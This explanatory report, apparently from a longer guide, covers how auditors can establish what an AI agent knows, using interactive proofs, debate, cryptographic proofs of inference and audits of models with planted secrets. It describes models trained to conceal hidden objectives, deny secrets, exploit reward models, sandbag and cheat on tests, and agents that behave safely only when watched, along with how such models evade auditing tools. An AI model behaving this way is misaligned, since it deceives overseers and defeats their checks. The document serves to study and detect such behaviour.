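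In 2026, ARC has a more ambitious goal. It now aims to explain everything the network computes, taking as given only facts about the data, in the simplest form that suffices. For example, "Aisle 4 is busy on Mondays" is simple enough to take as given, but "This agent always drives safely when watched" is not, because it is about as complicated as the agent itself. The explanation can leave out unimportant details because the estimator can handle them by running longer. ARC also accepts ordinary sampling for facts about the world because, in its view, training may have shaped a model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way.

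This is a reasonable answer about where to draw the line, but it gives much less reason to think that finding the explanations is practical. ARC says it does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". It has also mostly set aside its plan to detect when a model gives a good-looking output for the wrong reason, which it once proposed for the diamond-in-the-vault problem.

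Even a perfect estimate of how likely an agent is to misbehave would not reveal some triggers. For example, an agent could drive safely until somebody shows it the factors of N, the number whose two prime factors only the contractor knows. Any distribution of inputs that the auditor can write down gives those factors almost no probability, so the correct estimate of misbehaviour is almost zero, even though the contractor can cause it by revealing the factors. ARC accepts that it needs something more for such cases.

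In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director estimates a less than even chance that good explanations are feasible to find. The director gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The case for optimism is that when mathematicians have discovered surprising patterns by hand, they have reliably managed to explain them by hand. It is an open question whether the same is true of patterns discovered through training. The director thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has also launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks. The first round used networks with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own method began to do worse than sampling.

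### What an auditor can use now

An auditor with white-box access can look for circuits in a large model by patching, and treat any circuit found as a hypothesis. The auditor should report the inputs used, the patching values, the tolerance and how often the circuit matched the network on fresh inputs. The fresh inputs should include small variations on the originals, because most of the sampled circuits in Hadad and colleagues' tests failed on some input close to the ones used to find them.

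Proof is feasible if the behaviour depends on a small, separate network. For example, if the warehouse agent uses a small vision network to read the indicator lamp, the auditor could certify a circuit in that network within an hour or two and test the rest of the agent by other means. The auditor can also break a rare event into more common ones, as in the speeding example, as long as they state the independence assumption and the evidence for it in the finding. They can also use importance sampling if they can describe the distribution of inputs precisely enough to correct the count.

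Certified circuits for whole language models and ARC-style estimates for trained networks are still research topics. If the estimates become usable, they will probably require a record of how the network learned, which nobody can reconstruct from the finished weights. An insurer negotiating access today could therefore ask the developer to keep its training data, random seeds and intermediate versions of the model.

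## Asking for a proof that is cheap to check

So far the auditor has done all the searching. The developer usually has far more computing power, and an *interactive proof* lets the auditor use that power without trusting the developer. The developer is the *prover*, who argues for a claim, and the auditor is the *verifier*, who checks the argument by asking questions.

### Completeness, soundness and random challenges

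Suppose the developer claims that the wiring diagrams of two warehouses differ, so that no relabelling of the parts would turn one into the other. With thousands of parts, the auditor can't try every relabelling. Instead, the auditor secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, relabels its parts at random, and asks the developer which diagram it was. If the diagrams differ, a developer with enough compute can always tell. If they are the same apart from the labels, the developer can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly in twenty tests in a row. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, use the same puzzle, stated for graphs, to introduce the subject.

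An interactive proof needs two properties. *Completeness* means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. *Soundness* means no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) allow the verifier to be wrong up to a third of the time in either case, because the chance of error quickly becomes negligible when the protocol is repeated.

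Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. Adi Shamir later showed that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. This includes the camera question, even though "the camera is off in every compatible state" has no short certificate in general. The auditor has to exchange messages with a prover and accept a tiny chance of error.

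### The camera question in three rounds

Under the possible-worlds definition, K(φ) holds when the number of compatible states that violate φ is zero. The *sum-check protocol* lets a prover convince the auditor that a claimed value for that number is correct.

The auditor first turns the camera rules into arithmetic, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Rule 1 of the four-rule warehouse cuts the power when x₁ is on and x₂ is off, so x₁(1 − x₂) equals 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. The camera runs only if no rule applies. Multiplying together one minus each rule gives

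g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = [1 − x₁(1 − x₂)] · [1 − x₂(1 − x₃)] · [1 − x₃(1 − x₁)] · [1 − x₁x₂x₃],

which is 1 for settings that leave the camera on and 0 for the rest. Its sum over the eight settings is the number of violations. The protocol has one round per switch:

1. The prover states the sum, S.
2. The prover adds up g over all settings of x₂ and x₃, leaving x₁ as a variable x, and sends the resulting polynomial g₁(x).
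3. The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S, then picks a random number t₁ and sends it.
4. The prover fixes x₁ at t₁ and sends g₂(x), the sum over x₃ alone. The auditor checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(t₁) and sends a random t₂. The last round works the same way.
5. The auditor calculates g(t₁, t₂, t₃) directly from the rules and compares it with g₃(t₃).

The random numbers can be values other than 0 and 1. A switch can't be in position 3, but the polynomial still has a value there. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 101.

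In the four-rule warehouse only one setting, with every switch off, leaves the camera on. An honest prover therefore states S = 1. If the auditor happens to pick 3, 2 and 4, the run goes like this:

| Round | Polynomial sent | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Random number | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + x − 2x² | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 | −14 |
| 2 | −8 + 32x − 30x² | −8 − 6 = −14 | 2 | −64 |
| 3 | −4 + 24x + 16x² − 96x³ | −4 − 60 = −64 | 4 | −5,796 |

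From the rules, g(3, 2, 4) = 4 × 7 × 9 × (−23) = −5,796, so the auditor accepts.

Now suppose a dishonest prover states S = 0, which would mean that the agent knows the camera is off. The true g₁ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else:

| Round | Polynomial sent | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Random number | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2x² | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 | −17 |
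| 2 | −8 + 29x − 30x² | −8 − 9 = −17 | 2 | −70 |
| 3 | −4 + 18x + 16x² − 96x³ | −4 − 66 = −70 | 4 | −5,820 |

Every check in the table passes, but the rules still give −5,796, so the auditor rejects the claim.

Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false polynomial will probably have the wrong value at a random point, and the prover then has to defend that value with another false polynomial in the next round. In this run the prover would have escaped only if one of the three random numbers had been 0, a chance of about 3 percent. MIT gives the general bound: with m variables and degree at most d in each, a false claim gets through with probability at most md/p, where p is the prime, which is 9/101 here. The bound requires the prover to send g₁ before learning t₁, because a prover who already knew t₁ could make up a polynomial that passes.

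### Three hundred switches

For 300 switches, the auditor needs a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, so that a large count can't wrap round to zero. If no switch appears in more than 20 rules, the prover sends 300 polynomials with 21 coefficients each, about 240 kilobytes in all. A laptop can do the checks in well under a second, and the chance of accepting a false claim is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷.

The protocol lets the auditor use the developer's computing power, but no developer has enough to act as the prover. To write down even the first polynomial directly, the prover has to add up g over 2²⁹⁹ settings for each of several values of x, which is more work than checking every setting once.

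A real prover therefore needs a shortcut that exploits the structure of the rules. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) argue that hardly anyone used these protocols because naive provers list every possibility. They built a prover on *binary decision diagrams*, flowcharts that store a yes/no function compactly by merging identical branches. The polynomials the prover needs are intermediate steps of the ordinary diagram calculation, so proving the answer takes little more computation than finding it. For some sets of rules, the diagrams grow exponentially and this prover fails too.

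Czerner and colleagues extended the method to model checking temporal formulas. On the 53 benchmark problems that their program could solve within 15 minutes, verification never took more than 3.6 seconds, and the chance of missing an error stayed below three in ten million. Their program took nearly six times as long to find the answers as a standard program that produces no proof. To save memory, they run the protocol in reverse order, which is sound only if the prover keeps no memory of one question when it receives the next. They consider this reasonable for a prover that may be faulty but isn't malicious. An auditor who distrusts the developer should insist on the original order.

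Whichever prover the auditor uses, the proof is only about the formula. If the wiring plan omits the building's backup battery, the auditor will get a flawless proof about the building without that battery.

### Knowledge as something an auditor can extract

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also suggested that a machine can be said to know a secret if an efficient program with access to the machine can output the secret. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) found the usual formal versions of this idea inadequate and replaced them with a definition that works for provers with any amount of computing power.

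Suppose a secret number Y lets whoever has it switch the warehouse cameras off remotely, and the insurer asks whether the agent has it. The contractor publishes N, a product of two large primes, and X, the remainder when Y² is divided by N. Finding a square root of X is as hard as factoring N, so X doesn't give Y away. In one standard protocol, the prover shows that it has Y as follows:

1. The prover picks a random r and sends R, the remainder of r².
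2. The auditor tosses a coin.
3. For heads the prover sends r, and for tails it sends the remainder of rY.
4. The auditor squares the reply and compares the remainder with that of R (heads) or RX (tails).

In a small example, N = 77, Y = 10 and X = 23. If r = 6, then R = 36. The reply to heads is 6. The reply to tails is 60, and the auditor confirms that 60² and 36 × 23 both leave a remainder of 58 when divided by 77. An auditor who sees only one reply learns nothing about Y, but one who sees both can compute Y = 60/6 = 10.

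That division is the *knowledge extractor*. The auditor runs the agent until it has sent R, saves its state, and asks for the reply to heads. The auditor then restores the saved state and asks for the reply to tails. An agent that can answer both must contain enough information to compute a square root of X.

An agent without Y can still prepare for one side of the coin and succeed half the time. Bellare and Goldreich call this the *knowledge error*, κ. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability p, and p is greater than κ, the extractor must output the secret within an average number of steps of at most

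|x|ᶜ / (p − κ),

where |x| is the length of the problem and c is a constant. The same extractor has to work for every prover. Here κ = ½, so the bound is 50 times larger for an agent that succeeds 51 percent of the time than for one that always succeeds. Twenty runs one after another reduce κ to about one in a million.

The extractor definition avoids logical omniscience because a machine knows a square root of X only if an efficient program can use the machine to compute one. Under the possible-worlds definition, everyone who has seen N and X knows the roots, since the two numbers determine them. The extractor definition also differs from algorithmic knowledge, which depends on what the agent's own procedure answers. An agent that answers "?" when asked for Y but always completes the protocol has no algorithmic knowledge of Y, yet the extractor can get Y from it. Extraction is closest to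 behavioural knowledge, with the advantage that anyone can check the result by squaring it modulo N and comparing it with X.

In Bellare and Goldreich's formal model, the extractor needs only modest access to the prover. It can submit any beginning of a conversation and receive the prover's next message, which is roughly what ordinary access to a language model provides, but it can't see the prover's private information. Bellare and Goldreich say their definition covers the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates, not everything the prover knows.

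The extraction-based definition of knowledge doesn't carry over well to a fact like "the camera in aisle 4 is off". A program that always prints "off" would count as extracting that fact even from a machine with no information about the camera. Extraction shows knowledge only if the secret is too hard to find without the machine. For a yes/no fact, the auditor would have to require correct answers across many nights, and the extractor would then be much like a probe, with the same doubt about how much of the deduction it does itself. The definition also doesn't help show that an agent lacks Y, since an agent that has Y may decline to take part.

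### Proofs about learned models and their answers

Three lines of work apply these ideas to machine learning, each to prove something different. The earliest concerns the quality of a trained model. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a buyer whose seller has supposedly collected good data and trained a good model. The buyer can test the model on a few examples and find that it is, say, 80 percent accurate, but it is much harder to tell whether that is close to the best achievable accuracy.

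In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) asked when an untrusted prover can convince a verifier that a model is approximately correct, using less data than learning the model would take. For one class of functions, verification takes much less data than learning, even if the prover sends only a single message. For another, the verifier needs only random examples, while the prover chooses inputs and gets their labels. For a third, verification takes about as many examples as learning.

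A developer makes the same kind of claim when it reports that the best linear probe for the camera's status scores only 55 percent. The auditor can easily confirm that score, but the developer is also claiming that no linear probe does much better. The auditor can settle this with little compute by fitting a linear probe. For larger classes of probe, whether a proof would save compute depends on the class.

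*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prove each of its answers to a verifier. In the experiment, the model computes greatest common divisors. If it answers 18 for 252 and 198, it can support the answer with the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must then also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger.

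The guarantee has two parts. On most inputs, the model gives a correct answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. The second part, soundness, means that on every input the verifier is very likely to reject a wrong answer, whichever model produced it. Ordinary accuracy figures are averages, so they don't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Slides from an MIT course describe training such models either on transcripts of successful proofs or by reinforcement learning with the verifier's decision as the reward.

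A warehouse agent trained this way might answer "the camera is off" and attach one line from the rota and one from the wiring table as proof. That would be good evidence of algorithmic knowledge if the records are accurate. A missing proof would be weak evidence of ignorance, because the model may know the answer but be unable or unwilling to prove it.

### Proving which model produced an output

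The third use is to catch developers who answer an auditor's query with the response to a different input, which Goyal and colleagues' detectors could not do from predictions alone. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each output, it then supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that output from the auditor's input. Many such systems use sum-check, which, combined with cryptographic commitments, gives short proofs that reveal nothing else about the weights, according to the standards group ZKProof (2020). These proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power, but that is sufficient when the prover is a company.

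Cost is the main obstacle, but it is falling:

| System | Model size | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds, and 986 seconds for the commitment |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

The zkLLM figures for a 13-billion-parameter model come from *DiFR* (2025), which repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. That estimate looks too high. The developer has to commit to the weights only once, and a transformer can process a finished reply in a single pass, so the reply shouldn't need a separate proof for every token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, covers 512 tokens at once. Its proving time rose only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, as model size rose 104-fold. If proving time grew in proportion to size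 for larger models, a trillion-parameter model would take nearly three hours for each 512 tokens on the same hardware.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so a 32-layer model could use 34 machines at once to reduce the wait, which would then depend on the slowest layer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the source of the 388-second figure, describes a much faster method. The developer commits to every activation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The method relies on an assumption about networks, which the paper calls separability, instead of cryptographic assumptions, so it offers less protection against a developer who finds a way to violate separability.

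The warehouse auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample of runs. The 30,000 test pairs contain 60,000 runs, and proving one decision in each, at 388 seconds per proof, would take 270 days. If the developer first commits to all 60,000 outputs, the auditor can then pick 300 at random and ask for proofs of only those. This takes about 32 hours and, by the 3/ε rule, has a 95 percent chance of exposing a developer who substituted one output in a hundred.

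The proof shows that particular weights produced a particular output. To rely on it for the deployed agent, the insurer also needs evidence that the warehouse runs the same weights, such as occasional proofs for decisions the agent made on actual nights of operation.

### Two debaters and a judge

Sum-check works only if someone can write the claim as a formula. Suppose one step of an argument is "a careful person would read this message as a reference to the camera", and x is 1 if the message is present and 0 if it is absent. The protocol would have to evaluate that step at points like x = 3, where the question has no meaning. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call such a step an *oracle*, a black box that the parties can query but can't look inside, and explain that Shamir's theorem fails for computations that use one.

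In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, which handles oracles by adding a second prover. Two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE this way if both debaters play perfectly. Many PSPACE problems are about who wins a game with alternating moves. One debater, Alice, names the moves for one side, and her opponent, Bob, names the replies. The judge only has to check the final position. If Alice is right that her side can win, she has a winning move at every turn.

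The camera question needs just one turn. Alice claims that the camera is off in every setting, Bob tries to name a setting in which it is on, and the judge checks that setting. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but with 300 switches, Bob may have far too little to search the settings. If he finds nothing, Alice wins even if her claim is false.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption for some problems. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and human judges answer a constant number of questions however long the computation is. A person could help to check a whole legal contract by reading a few sentences of it. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.

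If the debaters break the problem down as they go instead, a dishonest one can exploit *obfuscated arguments*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. These are false arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, suppose Alice claims that the contractor's N, the product of two primes of a thousand digits each, is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob must choose a range where she is wrong, which she then divides into four, and so on. Bob can run a fast test that shows N is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor N, and choosing at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ debates.

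### Estimating where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into q smaller claims.
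3. Bob gives probabilities for how those smaller claims will turn out.
4. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities bear out what she said about his earlier one, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it for d rounds. A human judge settles the last one.

In the example, Bob gives each range a 25 percent chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range that doesn't contain it. Bob's estimate for that range is off by a quarter, his next estimate is off by a sixteenth at most, and Alice earns very little.

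The main theorem depends on *stability*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug favour it. Overturning the majority takes a quarter of those favourable studies, so the argument has ρ = 4 however many studies there are. With a stable argument whose steps she can all answer correctly, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. Against any Alice, some Bob holds her average to at most

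(share of her answers that are correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

for any chosen margin η. Training on these rewards therefore favours correct answers. Bob's computation is larger than Alice's by a factor that grows with 2³ᵠ, which is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the theorem's proof wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

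Without stability, the protocol fails safely, rejecting some true claims rather than accepting false ones. But it handles the exact camera claim badly. A single exception makes "Off in all of these settings" false, so splitting it into q parts gives ρ = q, and the debaters need about as many debates as there are settings to check. "The agent's route depends on the camera on most nights" suits this kind of debate much better, because a few misjudged nights don't change the answer.

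For an auditor, a bigger limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that training rewards push debaters towards correct answers, provided that training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes. They do not prove that the judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. The result is therefore more useful to a developer training a model than to an outsider who has to settle one claim in a week.

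Chen and colleagues also doubt debate's other assumptions, which are that the two systems are equally able and have the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. They show that one prover is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements changed. Suppose the developer labels 10,000 transcripts by whether the agent refers to the camera, and the conclusion would hold even if 100 labels were wrong. The auditor can then relabel a few hundred transcripts chosen at random and use a protocol to check the rest of the calculation. This doesn't work for every computation, because if one wrong label could reverse the conclusion, the auditor would have to check them all.

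### When "knows" has no formula

Nobody has a formula for "this language model knows that the camera is off", but an auditor can ask for proof of related facts, such as whether the rules and records settle the camera's status and whether the committed weights produced a given route. A developer could also prove that a particular probe, applied to committed activations, ranks the camera-off runs above the others 93 percent of the time, since that is only a calculation. To conclude from these facts that the model knows the camera is off, the auditor needs a definition of "knows", and someone has to judge whether the evidence meets it.

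*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) replaces the hand-written verifier with a trained one. The method can then be used where nobody can write down the checks, but a trained verifier can make mistakes that a prover learns to exploit. Human judges make mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, and that earlier guarantees by the same authors relied on an idealised verifier and independent rounds.

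Repeating a protocol makes errors rarer only if mistakes in different rounds are independent. An auditor who takes every detour round a dark lamp as a sign that the agent knows about the camera will make the same mistake in every round. More rounds won't correct it, but a second auditor might, if they work from a written definition of "knows" and haven't seen the first auditor's verdicts.

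## Checking the methods on models with planted secrets

If an auditor searches for a piece of knowledge and finds nothing, either the system lacks it or the tools missed it. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how often the tools miss knowledge that is there and how often they report knowledge that isn't. Researchers can measure both error rates on models with planted secrets, because they know what each model contains.

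A handful of models isn't enough to measure a tool's detection and false-alarm rates precisely. If the tool finds the secret in ten out of ten planted models, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it works on at least 74 percent of models made in the same way. If it raises no false alarms on ten harmless models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the same confidence level.

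### How researchers plant a secret

Researchers usually start from an existing language model and train it further:

1. They choose a secret, such as "the aisle 4 camera is off every night from 2 to 3 a.m."
2. They generate training material with another language model. This can be conversations in which the model acts on the secret, or invented reports and articles that describe it.
3. They add examples in which somebody asks about the secret and the model doesn't reveal it.
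4. They mix in ordinary conversations, so that the secret isn't the only thing the new material has in common.
5. They check that the model uses the secret, seldom admits to it, and otherwise performs like the original.

Careful projects include all five steps, but many published models were built without the fourth or with only part of the fifth. These omissions affect how well the audit tools seem to work.

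### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to exploit the errors of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which began with invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal why. A rebuilt version of the model also exploited the few biases that the researchers had left out of this later training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

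The four teams did not know the model's objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams found the objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only black-box access.

The result supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, but one failure against three successes is weak evidence. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. The invented documents described the biases openly, so a team that could search them had an advantage that an auditor of an ordinary model may not have.

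Some methods that don't need the weights also revealed the objective. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 percent of the continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 percent did. At those rates, an auditor needs about 25 continuations or 250 messages for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that reveals something. Both methods require control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer. On the rebuilt model, which was trained in a different way not to reveal the objective, both rates fell to almost zero.

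### Secrets that a model uses but denies

A hidden objective is hard to score because a team can be partly right. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used simpler secrets with definite answers. They trained three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
- One follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
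- One gives advice that fits a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

The training data never state the secret word or the user's gender, so the model has to infer them. A small language model acts as the auditor. It sees one conversation and the output of one tool, then guesses the secret. It gets one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction.

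In the best methods, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. This helps because a model that has learned to keep a secret usually begins with a refusal. In the warehouse, the auditor might begin the agent's answer with "The camera in aisle 4 is currently". In a variant, the model completes the user's next message, because secrecy training mostly covers what the model writes as the assistant.

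The *logit lens* reads a model's activations as if they were about to become words. A language model normally turns only its last layer into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(U · norm(h)).

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, norm rescales it, and U has one row of weights for each word. Multiplying U by the rescaled h gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. For a simple example without the rescaling, suppose h = (2, 1, 0) and the rows for "off", "on" and "aisle" are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the lens gives "off" 84 percent, "on" 11 percent and "aisle" 4 percent. The auditor would see "off" ranked first even if the agent went on to write "I have no information about the cameras".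 The lens needs no training, so it takes little more compute than running the model.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. A common version calculates

f = ReLU(E · h + b) and ĥ = D · f + c,

and training chooses E, b, D and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the features) small on average. The first term keeps f informative enough to rebuild h, and the second pushes most features to zero. People or language models then work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

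A single reply can activate hundreds of features, so Cywiński and colleagues rank them by average activation multiplied by log(1/d), where d is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one word in a thousand scores 13.8, while one with an average of 5 that is active on half of all words scores 3.5. Training an SAE takes far more compute than using the logit lens, but researchers have published SAEs for some open models. One of these was still informative after the model was trained further. In the rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active wherever the model exploited a bias. They ran no blind contest, so they don't know whether a team would have recognised what the feature meant.

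When the auditor asked for the secret directly, supplying the start of the reply worked over 90 percent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Guessing would get the gender right half the time. The method did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

The logit lens and the SAEs also beat guessing from the conversation alone on the gender and the instruction, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may then contain no sign of it. Auditors should therefore read activations while the system is performing a task that depends on the fact. The internal tools helped in most settings on ordinary requests of this kind. The same readings from the original model, which had no secret,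 generally gave no benefit, so the tools were picking up something the training had planted.

The first version of the paper ranked the methods differently. The researchers had trained the word and gender models without mixing in ordinary conversations, so the activations were always biased towards the secret, which made the internal tools look unrealistically good on the secret word. For the second version, they used ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, and the methods that supply the start of a reply did best in every setting.

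### Fifty-six models and one investigator

With so few models, it is hard to tell whether a tool works in general or only on one secret. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and being secretly loyal to Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour through either conversations or invented documents, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They report that before the training against confession, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 percent of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51 percent. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 percent.

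The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model under audit, and in most configurations it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 configurations 16 times on each model, for 11,648 runs in all. Average success rates included these:

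| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

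The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. It helped most with a model that gives Anthropic researchers only praise and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When the helper had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version planted through documents and 14 of 16 on the version planted through conversations.

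Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had behaviours planted through documents and weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. On models that combined the stronger training with behaviours planted through conversations, 9 of the 12 added tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

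Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, without involving the agent. Some tools that did well on this check failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One cause is that the agent didn't always use the tools it had. It never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Another cause is misleading output. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent also failed to interpret good evidence. One model's planted secret is that it cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

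A human auditor or a stronger model might use the tools better than Haiku 4.5 did. But the gap is a reason to test the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results, and not just the tool. The scoring was also generous, since a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one counted as a success. A client who received ten suspicions about the warehouse agent would want to know which to believe.

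### Harmless models that looked guilty

The UK AI Security Institute ran a contest that penalised auditors for wrongly suspecting harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of them to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on tests. A second team of three or four people had to work out which ones. Each sandbagging model did badly unless its input contained a secret password, which let the first team prove that the model could do better. To win, the second team had to give at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and at most 50 percent to every harmless one.

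In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second it had another 80 and could train the models. It gave these probabilities:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
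| Maple | harmless, sometimes switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would do as badly as the team did in the first phase about 19 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show the methods are worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues say one team and ten models, five of them from an earlier practice round, are too few to give a reliable error rate. They also say the rules probably led the team to exaggerate its probabilities. Even so, after the first phase the team wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

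Cedar was hard to catch because its trainers had taught it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. For comparison, the team had a small model that it knew to be harmless. Yew was a padded copy of that model, but the team expected a larger model to do better and mistook Yew's poor results for sandbagging.

Probes for deception gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. The team finally exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer, which restored its full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. But the same training sometimes raised harmless models' scores by 10 points, which is one reason the team went on suspecting Baobab.

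The team had done much better in the easier practice round, where the harmless models had no misleading habits. With 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms.

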